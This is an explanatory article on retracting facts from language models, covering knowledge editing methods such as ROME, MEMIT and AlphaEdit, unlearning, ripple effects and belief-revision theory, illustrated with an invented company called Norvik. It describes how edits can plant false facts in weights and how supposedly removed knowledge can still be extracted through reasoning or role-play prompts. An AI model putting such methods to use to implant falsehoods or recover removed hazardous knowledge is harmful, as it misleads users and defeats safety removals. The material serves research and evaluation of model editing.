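# Retracting a fact from a language model: editing, unlearning, ripple effects and checks on removal

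## What it means to retract a fact from a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on a large body of writing adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The model also learns facts this way. It will complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", although nobody entered that fact in a table. Some of what a model learns is false, some goes out of date, and some is true but dangerous to share. A developer may want to change one of these items and leave the rest alone, without the expense of retraining the model from the start.

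Retraction means any deliberate change after which the model no longer treats a given claim as true. Researchers usually write the claim as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Norvik, chief executive, Dana Reyes) for an invented company called Norvik. In a database of these triples, someone can simply find the row and overwrite or delete it. A language model has no such rows, which causes most of the difficulties of retraction.

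### How a transformer recalls a fact

The models in question are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the last word of "Beats Music is owned by" can draw on the name at the beginning. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive, so each position carries a running vector that accumulates information from layer to layer:

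$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is what attention adds, and $m^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Feed-forward blocks make up about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each block as a store of paired vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The block compares the incoming vector with every key, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it adds:

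$$m = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The function $f$ typically sets negative matches to zero. To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to read the 25 text passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows or phrases that end in a range of times.

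Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the same idea to facts, with a pattern for the subject as the key and information about that subject as the value. Their evidence came mainly from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each factual prompt normally, then with noise on the subject's name, then with the same noise but one internal vector restored to its value from the normal run. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the vector at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers accounted for most of that effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that factual associations are localised enough to edit directly, and they built a method that writes a new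 key and value into one layer.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the sequence of steps by which GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recall a fact. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the early feed-forward blocks add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at the end of its name. Information about ownership then moves to the last position in the prompt, where attention in the upper layers uses it to extract the matching attribute, "Apple". When the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by as much as 60%. They saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. The attention parameters often contained mappings from subjects to attributes too, so facts are not stored only in the feed-forward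 blocks.

### Why there is no single record to delete

The key-value picture is useful, but a layer's prediction usually comes from the sum of many memories, so a fact may not be stored in any single one. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual memory in it.

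*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) separates the contributions that add up to a model's answer, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part) promote things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others promote countries in general, including Italy and Spain, largely regardless of the building. Some heads do both, and the feed-forward blocks also promote countries. The model answers "Italy" because all of these contributions promote it, though most could not reliably produce the answer alone. An edit that suppresses one contribution may therefore leave the others strong enough to produce the old answer.

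Models can also often retrieve the same fact through more than one set of layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers, or route, that must process a subject before the model can answer correctly. They fed the remaining layers data about a different subject to make sure those layers were not helping. On 2,000 facts per model, the average route had about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial token vector as a step. They then searched for a different set of layers that also produced the correct answer, and found one for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative routes were longer and ran deeper into the network. It is unclear whether a model uses them without intervention, but an edit is an intervention, so a normally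 unused route could still matter.

The parameters a model uses to recall a fact also depend on the format of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters for small groups of components that support one fact in one format, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the group for one format lowered accuracy on facts about official languages by 29% to 89% in that format, but by at most 8% in the others. An edit aimed at open questions could therefore leave the old answer in place for multiple-choice questions.

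A model may also recall a fact in one language but not in another. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, for models of about 7 billion parameters, the number of facts recalled in at least one language is more than three times the number recalled in the average language.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports single neurons tied to one person or place, including one for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing that neuron's effect lowered a normalised score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The same test succeeded for 131 of 200 popular entities, though the effect was weaker in the other models tested. Because such a neuron gives access to everything the model holds about a person, it is a poor tool for changing one claim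 about Obama and keeping the rest. On present evidence, access to a subject can be concentrated in a few components in some models, while an individual fact usually depends on many.

### Three aims: replacement, withdrawal and removal

The right change depends on what is wrong with the claim. Suppose Dana Reyes has left Norvik and somebody else now runs it. The developer wants replacement, in which a new object takes the place of the old one. When a user asks who runs Norvik, the model should answer with the successor's name. It should still be able to answer that Reyes once ran the company, since that remains true. Work on replacement is usually called knowledge editing, which means changing a trained model's outputs about a specific fact without full retraining.

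The suitable aim for a false accusation is withdrawal, in which the model stops asserting the claim and puts nothing in its place. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb published *AI hallucinations*, a statement on its complaint against OpenAI on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian user of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had told Holmen that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Substituting another object would not correct the claim, because there was no crime to assign to anyone else. Such cases have also reached the courts, where in July 2026 Google failed to get out of a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

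A dangerous laboratory procedure, such as a working protocol for producing a pathogen, is a problem because it is accurate, so correcting it would make no sense. Stopping the model from stating it in ordinary conversation is not enough if a determined user can still extract the steps. The developer needs removal, which means that nobody can recover the knowledge from the model. This is by far the most demanding aim, because every possible attempt at recovery has to fail.

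Success at one of these aims can be failure at another. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to all three requests. For the accusation, that is what Holmen would want. For Norvik it is a failure, because the user needed the successor's name. For the laboratory procedure it settles very little, because the model may still have the knowledge it no longer states, as an experiment by Elhelo and colleagues suggests. They switched off the components that Gemma-2-9B used to answer, in a given format, which country a landmark is in. Direct accuracy fell by 20% to 72%, depending on the format. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, accuracy fell by only 12% to 30%, apparently because reasoning drew on components tied to other formats. Knowledge that no longer shows in ordinary answers but is still present in the weights is called hidden knowledge, and detecting it requires separate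 tests.

A developer can also remove too much. If the developer only wanted to replace the fact about Dana Reyes's former job, removing her from the model completely would erase true information about her career as well.

The Norwegian case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which aim a company has achieved. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI had since updated ChatGPT to search for information about people when users ask who they are, and that it no longer called Holmen a murderer. These changes amount to withdrawal, but noyb objected that the false data might still be in the model and that Holmen had no way to check. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* noted that a chatbot can also invent a false claim without having stored it. If that happened here, the weights contained no accusation to delete, only a tendency to make one up, which deleting a supposed record would not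 have fixed. The public accounts don't establish whether the claim was stored or invented.

### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

Facts depend on one another, so retracting one raises the question of what happens to related facts. Researchers call this the ripple effect, but they use the term in two nearly opposite senses.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines a ripple effect as the set of further facts that a model must add, change or delete to stay consistent with an edit. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the league he plays in changes, and probably his country of residence. The size of the set varies a great deal. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city's inhabitants, among much else, whereas giving the musician Prince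 another sibling would affect few other facts. Ripple effects in this sense are desirable, and the paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, tests whether edited models show them.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses "ripple effect" to mean damage to other facts. An edit changes parameters that other facts share, so it disturbs the model's memory of those facts, even logically unrelated ones, and especially those with similar internal representations. Under this definition, editing methods should eliminate the ripple effect completely. Taken literally, that would count against an edit that correctly updated Messi's league, because the league was not part of the instruction. Whether a report of "low ripple effects" is good or bad therefore depends on which definition it uses.

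Using separate terms for the wanted and unwanted parts of the ripple effect avoids the confusion. Propagation is the wanted part, in which facts that depend on the edited one change with it. Collateral damage is the unwanted part, in which unrelated facts or general abilities get worse. "Ripple effect" alone covers any change in other facts that follows from an edit or ought to follow from it. Both parts can occur in one retraction. If a chatbot stops saying that Holmen killed his sons, it should also stop saying that he went to prison, which is propagation. According to Heise, the chatbot correctly gave his hometown and the number, sexes and ages of his children. If the model held those details and the retraction removed them, that would be collateral damage.

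### The forget set and the retain set

A triple is a convenient way to represent who a company's chief executive is, but a laboratory procedure consists of connected material, including ingredients, quantities, conditions, and the reasons why one step works and another fails. Developers usually try to remove such material through unlearning, which is further training or another intervention meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned the material. They define the task with two sets of examples, a forget set that the model is supposed to lose and a retain set that it is supposed to keep. For the pathogen protocol, the forget set might contain texts and questions about its steps, and the retain set might contain ordinary microbiology and general writing.

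The forget set and the retain set are both samples, and they leave out much of the information in the model. A forget set that contains only open questions may miss the components the model uses to answer multiple-choice questions about the same facts. If the retain set leaves out routine vaccine research, for instance, developers can't use it to detect that the model has lost that information too.

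## Deciding what should change and what should stay

A forget set is a sample of the answers a retraction should change, and a retain set is a sample of the answers it should leave alone. A developer therefore has to write down what belongs in each group before changing the model. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the same problem for ideal reasoners since the 1970s, under the name of belief revision. The standard theory, known as AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. A language model is far from an ideal reasoner, but retracting a fact from one involves most of the choices that AGM describes.

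### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM treats a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, $K$, that includes everything that follows logically from them. No real person works out every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on this set. Expansion adds a sentence $p$ and takes nothing away:

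$$K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$$

Here $\mathrm{Cn}$ stands for all the logical consequences of a set. Contraction, written $K \div p$, gives up $p$ and adds nothing. Revision, written $K * p$, adds $p$ and gives up whatever it must to keep the result consistent. The Levi identity builds revision from the other two operations:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To revise by $p$, the reasoner first gives up not-$p$ and then adds $p$. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the first step as removing any sentences that would conflict with the new belief. The order matters because, in classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner who added $p$ while still holding not-$p$ would have to believe everything.

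Withdrawal corresponds to contraction. Replacement resembles revision, but revision does not guarantee that the old fact is dropped. Suppose a model holds that Dana Reyes is chief executive of Norvik, and the developer adds that Tomas Berg is. These conflict only if Norvik has a single chief executive, so a reasoner could restore consistency by giving up that assumption and concluding that Reyes and Berg share the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an operation, $K[p/q]$, whose result must contain $q$ and must not contain $p$. This is closer to what the developer wants. AGM has no counterpart to removal, because an ideal reasoner has no hidden knowledge that could remain after a sentence leaves the set.

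### Why contraction has no unique answer

Deleting one sentence is often not enough, because other sentences may imply it. Call the claim that Reyes is chief executive of Norvik $c$, and suppose the model also holds two others:

- $f$: Dana Reyes is Norvik's founder.
- $g$: Norvik's founder is its chief executive.

Together $f$ and $g$ imply $c$. If the developer deletes only $c$, a reasoner can derive it again, so the developer must also delete $f$ or $g$. Deleting either one is enough, and logic alone does not determine which.

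AGM makes this precise using the largest subsets that do not imply $c$. For the set $\{c, f, g\}$, these are $\{f\}$ and $\{g\}$. Picking one of them keeps as much as possible, while keeping only what they have in common loses both $f$ and $g$. The 1985 paper's solution was to pick the best subsets with a selection function and keep whatever they share. The criterion for "best" has to come from outside the logic. Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by their usefulness in inquiry, so that a reasoner would give up a single factual statement before a law of nature.

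Kernel contraction instead finds every minimal set of sentences that implies $c$, here $\{c\}$ and $\{f, g\}$, and removes at least one sentence from each. This method is more practical for a developer because it lists the ways the claim could come back.

Contraction also requires deciding what to do with other sentences that may depend on $c$. Suppose the model answers that Reyes works at Norvik's Oslo head office. If this came from a staff directory, it can stay without $c$, but if the model only inferred it from her job, it should be removed too. Logicians represent this difference with a belief base, a set of independently held beliefs from which all the others are derived. A derived belief is dropped when it loses its support. Two models could therefore give identical answers before a retraction but need to give different ones afterwards, and a developer cannot tell from the original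 answers alone which case applies.

One AGM condition, recovery, requires that restoring a sentence also restores every belief given up with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. New information leads them to give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Recovery requires them to keep the conditional "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer". When they later learn that George is a shoplifter, and so a criminal, they must believe again that he is a mass murderer. Contraction on a belief base avoids this problem because the person never held that conditional independently. A developer who withdraws a false accusation could check for the same failure by telling the model something minor and true about the person, then asking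 about the accusation again.

### The Norvik claim under each aim

For Norvik, the developer first lists the claim, its two supports $f$ and $g$, and two consequences: Reyes works at the Oslo head office, and she reports to the board. The developer then adds three independent facts: Reyes trained as a marine engineer, Norvik makes tidal sensors, and Ivar Lunde is chief executive of another company, Halden Shipping. Each of these three facts shares one element with the retracted triple, so they are good places to check for unintended changes.

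In a replacement, the old claim was true but the world has changed. Belief-revision theorists call this updating. Here, Reyes has left Norvik and Berg has taken over as chief executive. For such cases, Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each sentence, so that "Reyes is chief executive" can stay true of last year and be false of today. Reyes is still the founder, but "Norvik's founder is its chief executive" is now true only of the past. Berg now works at the Oslo head office and reports to the board, because the general rules about Norvik's chief executive still hold. The developer has to specify that Reyes left the company, because if she had become chair of the board instead, she might still work in the same building.

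**Withdrawal.** The claim came from a magazine profile that the publisher has retracted, and the developer does not know who runs Norvik. The model should neither assert nor deny the claim. The company register lists Reyes as founder, but the claim that the founder runs the company appeared only in the profile, so the developer should keep $f$ and remove $g$. The developer should also remove both consequences unless a separate source supports them.

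**Removal.** Reyes really is chief executive, but she has received serious threats, and nobody should be able to learn her position from the model. Her role as founder is public, so deleting $f$ would protect very little. An attacker who already knows $f$ needs only $g$, so $g$ must be removed. The fact that she reports to the board must also be removed, because in this example only the chief executive does, so it implies the claim. Her place of work does not imply the claim but is a strong clue, so it should be removed too. Logicians call this package contraction, in which every item on a list must be removed. Deep unlearning, the subject of a later section, applies a similar idea to language models. Even after a perfect contraction, an attacker could guess that Reyes is chief executive, because founders often run their companies.

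These decisions give the following test list.

| Question | Replacement | Withdrawal | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Norvik's chief executive? | Berg | No name | No name, even under attempts at extraction |
| Who ran Norvik last year? | Reyes | No name | No name, even under attempts at extraction |
| Does Reyes work at Norvik's Oslo head office? | No | Doesn't know | Doesn't know, even under attempts at extraction |
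| Does Reyes report to Norvik's board? | No, Berg does | Doesn't know | Doesn't know, even under attempts at extraction |
| Who founded Norvik? | Reyes | Reyes | Reyes |
| Does Norvik's founder run it? | Not any more | Doesn't know | Doesn't know, even under attempts at extraction |
| What did Reyes train as? | Marine engineer | Marine engineer | Marine engineer |
| What does Norvik make? | Tidal sensors | Tidal sensors | Tidal sensors |
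| Who runs Halden Shipping? | Lunde | Lunde | Lunde |

The developer should ask every question both before and after the retraction, to check which facts the model could already recall. Each question should also be asked in several formats, since recall can depend on the format. The developer can use the six criteria of the RippleEdits benchmark to generate questions about consequences more systematically.

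The withdrawal column needs a measure that can register "neither". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose measuring a model's credence, or strength of belief, from its replies to the question "Is it the case that $p$?":

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes", and $ds(p)$ is the total for replies that dissent. The formula leaves out every other reply. Suppose that after a withdrawal the model has a 95% chance of replying "I don't know", a 4% chance of "yes" and a 1% chance of "no". The formula gives a credence of 0.8, although the model hardly ever asserts the claim. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by training a classifier on a model's internal activity to sort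 statements into true, false and neither, where "neither" represents suspended belief and is the right target for a withdrawal.

### Why real edits are harder to specify

The Norvik table is easy to fill in because its author can decide what the facts are. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the right answers for real edits may be unknown. They describe twelve open problems: five with defining the task, three with building benchmarks, and four with the assumption that models have editable beliefs.

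The first definition problem is that two rational reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start from different assumptions, so judging an edited model requires knowing what else it believes. Many edits also leave several possible worlds open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, for example, both could be American or both Canadian. A developer might want to stress-test an editing method with drastic changes, such as making the moon out of cheese, but nobody can list what would follow. Edit requests also usually come as bare sentences with no source, which leaves it unclear whether a model should accept them or resist them as untrustworthy. Finally, keeping beliefs consistent takes computation, and an agent that spent all its computation on consistency could do nothing else.

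The main difficulty in building benchmarks is labelling how much one fact should affect another. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Existing datasets also contain vague claims, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Most evaluations change true answers to false ones, although earlier work found that planting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. As models improve, their remaining mistakes are in the subjects where reliable labels are hardest to obtain.

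### An edited model against an ideal reasoner

To avoid the labelling problem, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took names and relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and linked the relations in pairs so that, for example, where people studied affected their likely occupation. They then generated a corpus of 204 million tokens covering 100,000 facts and trained a small, 83-million-parameter transformer on it from scratch. The model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

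The ideal reasoner was a Bayesian model, which means that it updated its probabilities by the standard rule for learning from evidence. It counted how often each sentence appeared in the corpus and treated an edit as further observations, with enough weight to give the new fact a probability of at least 0.95. To predict someone's occupation $o$, it averaged over the places $u$ where that person $s$ might have studied:

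$$p(o \mid s) = \sum_u p(o \mid u)\, p(u \mid s)$$

An edit that changes the place of study therefore changes the likely occupation. The researchers made 5,000 test cases and edited the language model by adding a rank-one matrix to its feed-forward weights. They then compared its answers with those of the Bayesian model.

The two agreed on the edited sentence itself in 100% of cases. But when the edit should also have changed the answer about a dependent fact, agreement on that fact fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. The average error in the model's probabilities for those facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Facts about other subjects barely changed. In one example, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not give the new answer. It also failed to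 accept the statement that the new sentence "is true", even though it now produced the sentence itself.

The 1% figure may not hold for larger models. The researchers tested one editing method on one small model, which had memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", apparently without learning what those words mean. Its probabilities for logically related sentences were incoherent before any edit. The Bayesian model used as the standard is also debatable, because it predicts a person's occupation from their place of study alone and gives no extra weight to sentences in the corpus that state that person's occupation. A human editor who knew that Coates was a producer might see no reason to revise her occupation after learning that she had gone to a different university. The experiment does show that a model can learn an edited sentence perfectly and still fail to draw inferences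 from it. Testing only the edited sentence would have made every edit look successful.

### Do models have beliefs to revise?

The remaining four problems are reasons to doubt the comparison with belief revision itself. A model might simulate the many authors of its training text and have no single set of beliefs of its own. It might be more like a database, which stores whatever people put into it. Even if it has beliefs, a few steps of training on one sentence might not engage any ability to revise them. It can also express confidence through the probability it gives to an answer or through words such as "I am 80% sure", and an edit could change one without changing the other.

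Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief is defective just for being false. A model trained only to predict text has a different aim, so a false picture of the world would not be a defect if it improved the model's predictions. They conclude that such models do not generally have beliefs, but that models later trained to give truthful answers may. That depends partly on how closely the training tracks truth, and they acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they think is true. Hase and Hofweber worked on both papers, and the argument in this one limits what the editing experiment can show, because the 83-million-parameter model was not trained for truthfulness and so, by this standard, may have had no beliefs to revise.

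Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it will do. They gave each model 16 prompts about the same uncertain question, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. The questions came from screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. The researchers acknowledge that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

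Some of these beliefs are also more secure than others. Dies and colleagues studied 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. To measure a belief's stability, they considered the other statements that the model does not reject and calculated the share that leave its support for the belief above a threshold. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities but 0.71 for the uses of medicines. When a user challenged beliefs that a model held equally strongly, the less stable ones usually shifted more. A replacement could therefore seem secure when tested alone but weaken when challenged in conversation. A later section describes tests of belief depth, which check implanted claims for this kind of weakness.

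Context also complicates the comparison. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) report in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes, not just what it is willing to say. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half of the variation in the probabilities given for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model had happened to follow first. It is also unclear whose beliefs these are. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several candidates in *Where is the Mind?*, including a single running conversation and a persona that the model adopts. If personas can differ in what they believe, an edit might correct the ordinary assistant's answer about Norvik but leave the old answer in place when a user asks the model to play a business journalist, so role-play prompts are worth adding to the test list.

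Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated on evidence in a prompt, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. But editing the weights may not draw on the same ability as updating on a prompt. Hase and colleagues point out that ordinary training never requires a model to work out the consequences of a changed fact, although they also cite work in which models learned more from reliable sources during further training.

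A developer can write a useful test list without settling any of this, because the list specifies the model's answers, not its states of mind. If a model is really a database, its developers are responsible for its inconsistencies and need the list even more. Hase and colleagues still regard editing as necessary and want the task defined better. Some of the problems they raise can be partly remedied. Recording the source, date and reason for an edit supplies missing context, and questioning the model before the edit reveals some of its background beliefs. Where the right answer is uncertain, the developer can still rule out wrong ones. For example, if Reyes has left Norvik and nobody knows where she works now, the answer "at Norvik" should still fail the test.

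## Editing one fact directly in the weights

The most direct way to replace a fact is to change the weights that produce the old answer. Locate-and-edit methods do this in one or a few feed-forward blocks. They find the block output that would make the model give the new answer, then adjust the block's weights to produce that output for the fact's subject. The results below come from open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Most of the tests insert false facts, which the model is unlikely to favour before the edit.

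### ROME: one fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, on the causal tracing experiments described earlier. Suppose a model completes "The chief executive of Norvik is" with "Dana Reyes", and a developer wants it to give "Tomas Berg" instead. To make this edit, ROME needs a layer, a key, a value and a formula that relates them.

Causal tracing supplies the layer. With noise on the subject's name, the indirect effect of an internal vector is the amount of probability that restoring the vector returns to the original answer $o$:

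$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

In GPT-2 XL, the average effect at the last token of the subject's name peaked at 6.6 percentage points for feed-forward blocks, compared with 1.6 for attention. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward block in the middle layers. The researchers chose the layer using averages over many facts, so it is the same for every fact in a given model.

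The key represents the subject. A feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a pattern of activity across thousands of units, and the second, $W$, turns that pattern into the block's output. In the key-value picture from the first section, each unit has its own key, but ROME treats the whole pattern as a single key and the output as its value. The developer computes the key for Norvik, $k_*$, by running the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Norvik", recording the pattern at the last token of the name, and taking the average. Averaging makes the key less dependent on the words before the name.

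The value, $v_*$, is the output that would make the model answer "Tomas Berg". To find it, the developer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the block's output vector at the last token of "Norvik" until the model predicts the new name. The adjustment uses gradient descent, a procedure of repeated small improvements. A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model completes "Norvik is a", so that the model still treats Norvik as a company.

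The last step writes the pair into the weights:

$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad L = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$W'$ is the edited matrix, and the superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The numerator of $L$ is the gap between the output the developer wants and the block's current output. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale. $C$ measures how strongly the units are active, alone and together, when the model processes ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia as $C = KK^T$, where the columns of $K$ are keys. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. $W'$ has the smallest total squared error on the keys already stored of all the matrices that do this. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, called a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

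The same formula gives the effect on any other key $k$:

$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every other key receives the same change as Norvik's, multiplied by a number that measures how much the two keys overlap.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they wrote for this purpose. They measured efficacy (the new answer becomes more probable than the old one), generalisation (it does so for reworded prompts too) and specificity (similar subjects keep their correct answers). Across 2,000 separate edits to GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for generalisation and 78.9% for specificity, compared with 83.0% specificity for the unedited model. Ordinary further training on the new statement matched ROME's efficacy, but specificity fell to 10.3% because most similar subjects got the new answer too.

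ROME's edits work in only one direction. The association from Norvik to Berg is separate from the reverse association, so a developer who wants the model to complete "Tomas Berg is the chief executive of" needs a second edit. An edited model also makes up supporting detail. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

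Developers usually have several facts to correct, and ROME's edits interfere with each other. When researchers applied them to GPT-J one after another, the method worked well for 10 facts but was already declining at 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

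For each fact, MEMIT first finds the running vector that the model should have at the last token of the subject's name after layer 8. It then works upwards. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the present vector and the wanted one, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so the method recomputes the keys each time. Within a layer, the change to $W$ is

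$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and each column of $R$ is the change in the block's output required for one of those facts. $C_0$ is the same kind of statistic as ROME's $C$, multiplied by a weight that the developer sets. A higher weight preserves old associations better but makes the new ones less accurate. ROME requires an exact match for its one fact, whereas MEMIT minimises the combined error on new and old facts, so a new fact can fall slightly short of its target.

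After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalisation and 73.7% for specificity. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, the same as choosing between the two answers at random. Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT handles only directed subject-relation-object triples and does not cover procedural, mathematical or spatial knowledge.

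### AlphaEdit: protecting a chosen set of keys

MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the trade by allowing only changes that leave a chosen set of keys alone. They take the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions in which none of these keys has any component. These directions make up the null space. A projection matrix $P$ removes everything outside it, so that $PK_0 = 0$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then has no effect on the protected keys:

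$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The change that AlphaEdit adds to the weights is

$$\Delta P = R K_1^T P\,(MP + I)^{-1}, \qquad M = K_1 K_1^T + K_p K_p^T$$

$M$ combines the keys of the new facts with $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits, so that later edits disturb earlier ones less. The identity matrix $I$ comes from regularisation, a penalty on large changes.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for efficacy, 94.2% for generalisation and 67.9% for specificity, while MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6% on the same measures. The unedited model's specificity was 89.5%, so AlphaEdit still changed many answers about similar subjects. AlphaEdit's guarantee applies only to keys in $K_0$, and only approximately, because real keys have at least a small component in almost every direction. The researchers therefore treat a direction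 as free when the keys' presence in it falls below a threshold.

### A two-dimensional example

A block with two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so the block returns every key unchanged before the edit. Suppose the key for Norvik is $k_* = (1, 0)$ and the value that produces "Tomas Berg" is $v_* = (0, 1)$. The key for Halden Shipping, another company, is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with Norvik's. The key for Dana Reyes is $(0, 1)$, which has no overlap with Norvik's because the two are at right angles.

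The gap $v_* - Wk_*$ is $(-1, 1)$ and the denominator is 1, so ROME gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Norvik's key now returns $(0, 1)$, as the developer wanted. Halden Shipping's key returns $(0, 1.4)$, because its overlap with Norvik's key is 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change. Dana Reyes's key still returns $(0, 1)$.

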